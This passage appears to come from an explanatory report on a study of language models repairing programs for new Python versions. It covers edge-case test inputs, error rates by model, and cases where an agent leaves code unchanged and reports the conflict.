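A model that misreads a release note might write tests that contain the same mistake. Chen and colleagues checked for this after obtaining their main results, using 21 tasks for which every model had written valid test inputs. On average, a model's own inputs missed 16.1% of its wrong repairs, compared with 18.7% for inputs from a different model. Inputs from GPT-5.6-luna worked best overall. How well a model writes tests may therefore matter more than whether it also wrote the repair, but this comparison was small and descriptive.

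### Wrong repairs that pass the edge input

The 233 hard fragments give the same output as the old program on typical inputs. Of the 297 wrong programs built with them, 31 still passed the check with the edge input (16.8% when averaged over tasks). With the inputs from GPT-5.6-luna, 24 passed, and only 10 passed both checks.

These programs passed the edge input because it tests only one point in the range that changed. For example, one task concerns Python's limit on how many digits a whole number can have when it is converted to or from text. A repair that sets this limit slightly wrong can handle an extremely long number correctly and still fail on numbers just above or below the real limit. Inputs on both sides of a documented limit would be a better test than another very long number.

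Models seldom chose these programs. Across all four, the check accepted a repair containing a hard fragment 12 times on typical inputs and 3 times on the edge input. So the 16.8% is closer to a worst case than to the rate a developer should expect.

### When models write the whole program

A menu can make repair easier by ruling out mistakes that a model might otherwise make. Chen and colleagues therefore added a preregistered test in which three models wrote the complete new program, four times for each of the 52 tasks. The table covers wrong programs that ran without error on the typical input.

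| Model | Wrong programs | Passed typical inputs (%) | Also passed edge input (%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7 | 11.4 | Main preregistered test, supported |
| qwen3.6 | 65 | 65.3 | 11.3 | Secondary preregistered test, supported |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71.3 | 48.1 | Descriptive |

The edge input clearly helped with the first two models, though both narrowly missed Chen and colleagues' prediction that no more than 10% of wrong programs would pass it. It caught far fewer of GPT-5.6-luna's mistakes. The 23 wrong programs came from only nine documented changes, so the 48.1% is very uncertain, but it suggests that a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to detect.

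GPT-5.6-luna also made fewer mistakes. Using the published counts, the next table shows how many of the accepted programs were wrong.

| Model | With typical inputs | With the edge input |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 25 of 119 (21%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| qwen3.6 | 47 of 156 (30%) | 9 of 118 (8%) |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 17 of 193 (9%) | 12 of 188 (6%) |

After the edge check, an accepted program was about equally likely to be wrong whichever model had written it, but GPT-5.6-luna produced many more correct programs. The check accepted every correct program that ran without an error.

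The models also wrote tests for these programs, but the expected outputs they gave were often wrong. These errors would have made 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs fail the tests, along with 49% of qwen3.6's and 13% of GPT-5.6-luna's. Taking the expected output from the old program avoids this problem, provided that program still runs and its output is still what the project needs.

Chen and colleagues didn't use a flagship model to repair code or write tests, and their programs were much smaller than a typical project. Today's best models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the study can't show whether an edge-case input would reveal the mistakes they still make.

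### When to make no repair

An agent should leave an old program unchanged if it still does everything it should on the new version, or if every possible repair would break something the program has to do.

One of the 7 tasks with no correct repair uses Python's `random.shuffle`, which puts a list in random order. Python has removed the function's second parameter, which let a program supply its own random numbers, and none of the replacements on the menu reproduces the old order. With any of them, a program that has to repeat an earlier shuffle exactly, perhaps to check a past prize draw, would give a different result without raising an error.

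A programmer could still copy the old shuffling method into the project, so "no correct repair" means only that none of the options offered is correct. The label also depends on requiring the old output. When Chen and colleagues dropped that requirement in an earlier study, four such tasks, including this one, gained correct repairs. Any properly random order is acceptable here if nobody needs to repeat an old shuffle.

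An agent may also have to stop because it can't tell whether a repair is safe. Bloomberg's system declines to propose a Python change if, for example, it can't determine which packages a program needs. It proposed changes for 80% of projects in the simplest group and about 55% in two harder groups, and most of the rest were deliberate refusals. When the J.P. Morgan system stops, it gives the developer a summary of what it tried.

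If the agent makes no repair, the old version usually stays in use longer, which is a risk if the new one fixes a security flaw. The decision is easier if the agent reports the exact conflict. For the ledger program, it could leave Python 3.9 in place, show that ten entries of 0.1 add up to 0.9999999999999999 there but 1.0 in the new version, and ask which total the ledger should use.
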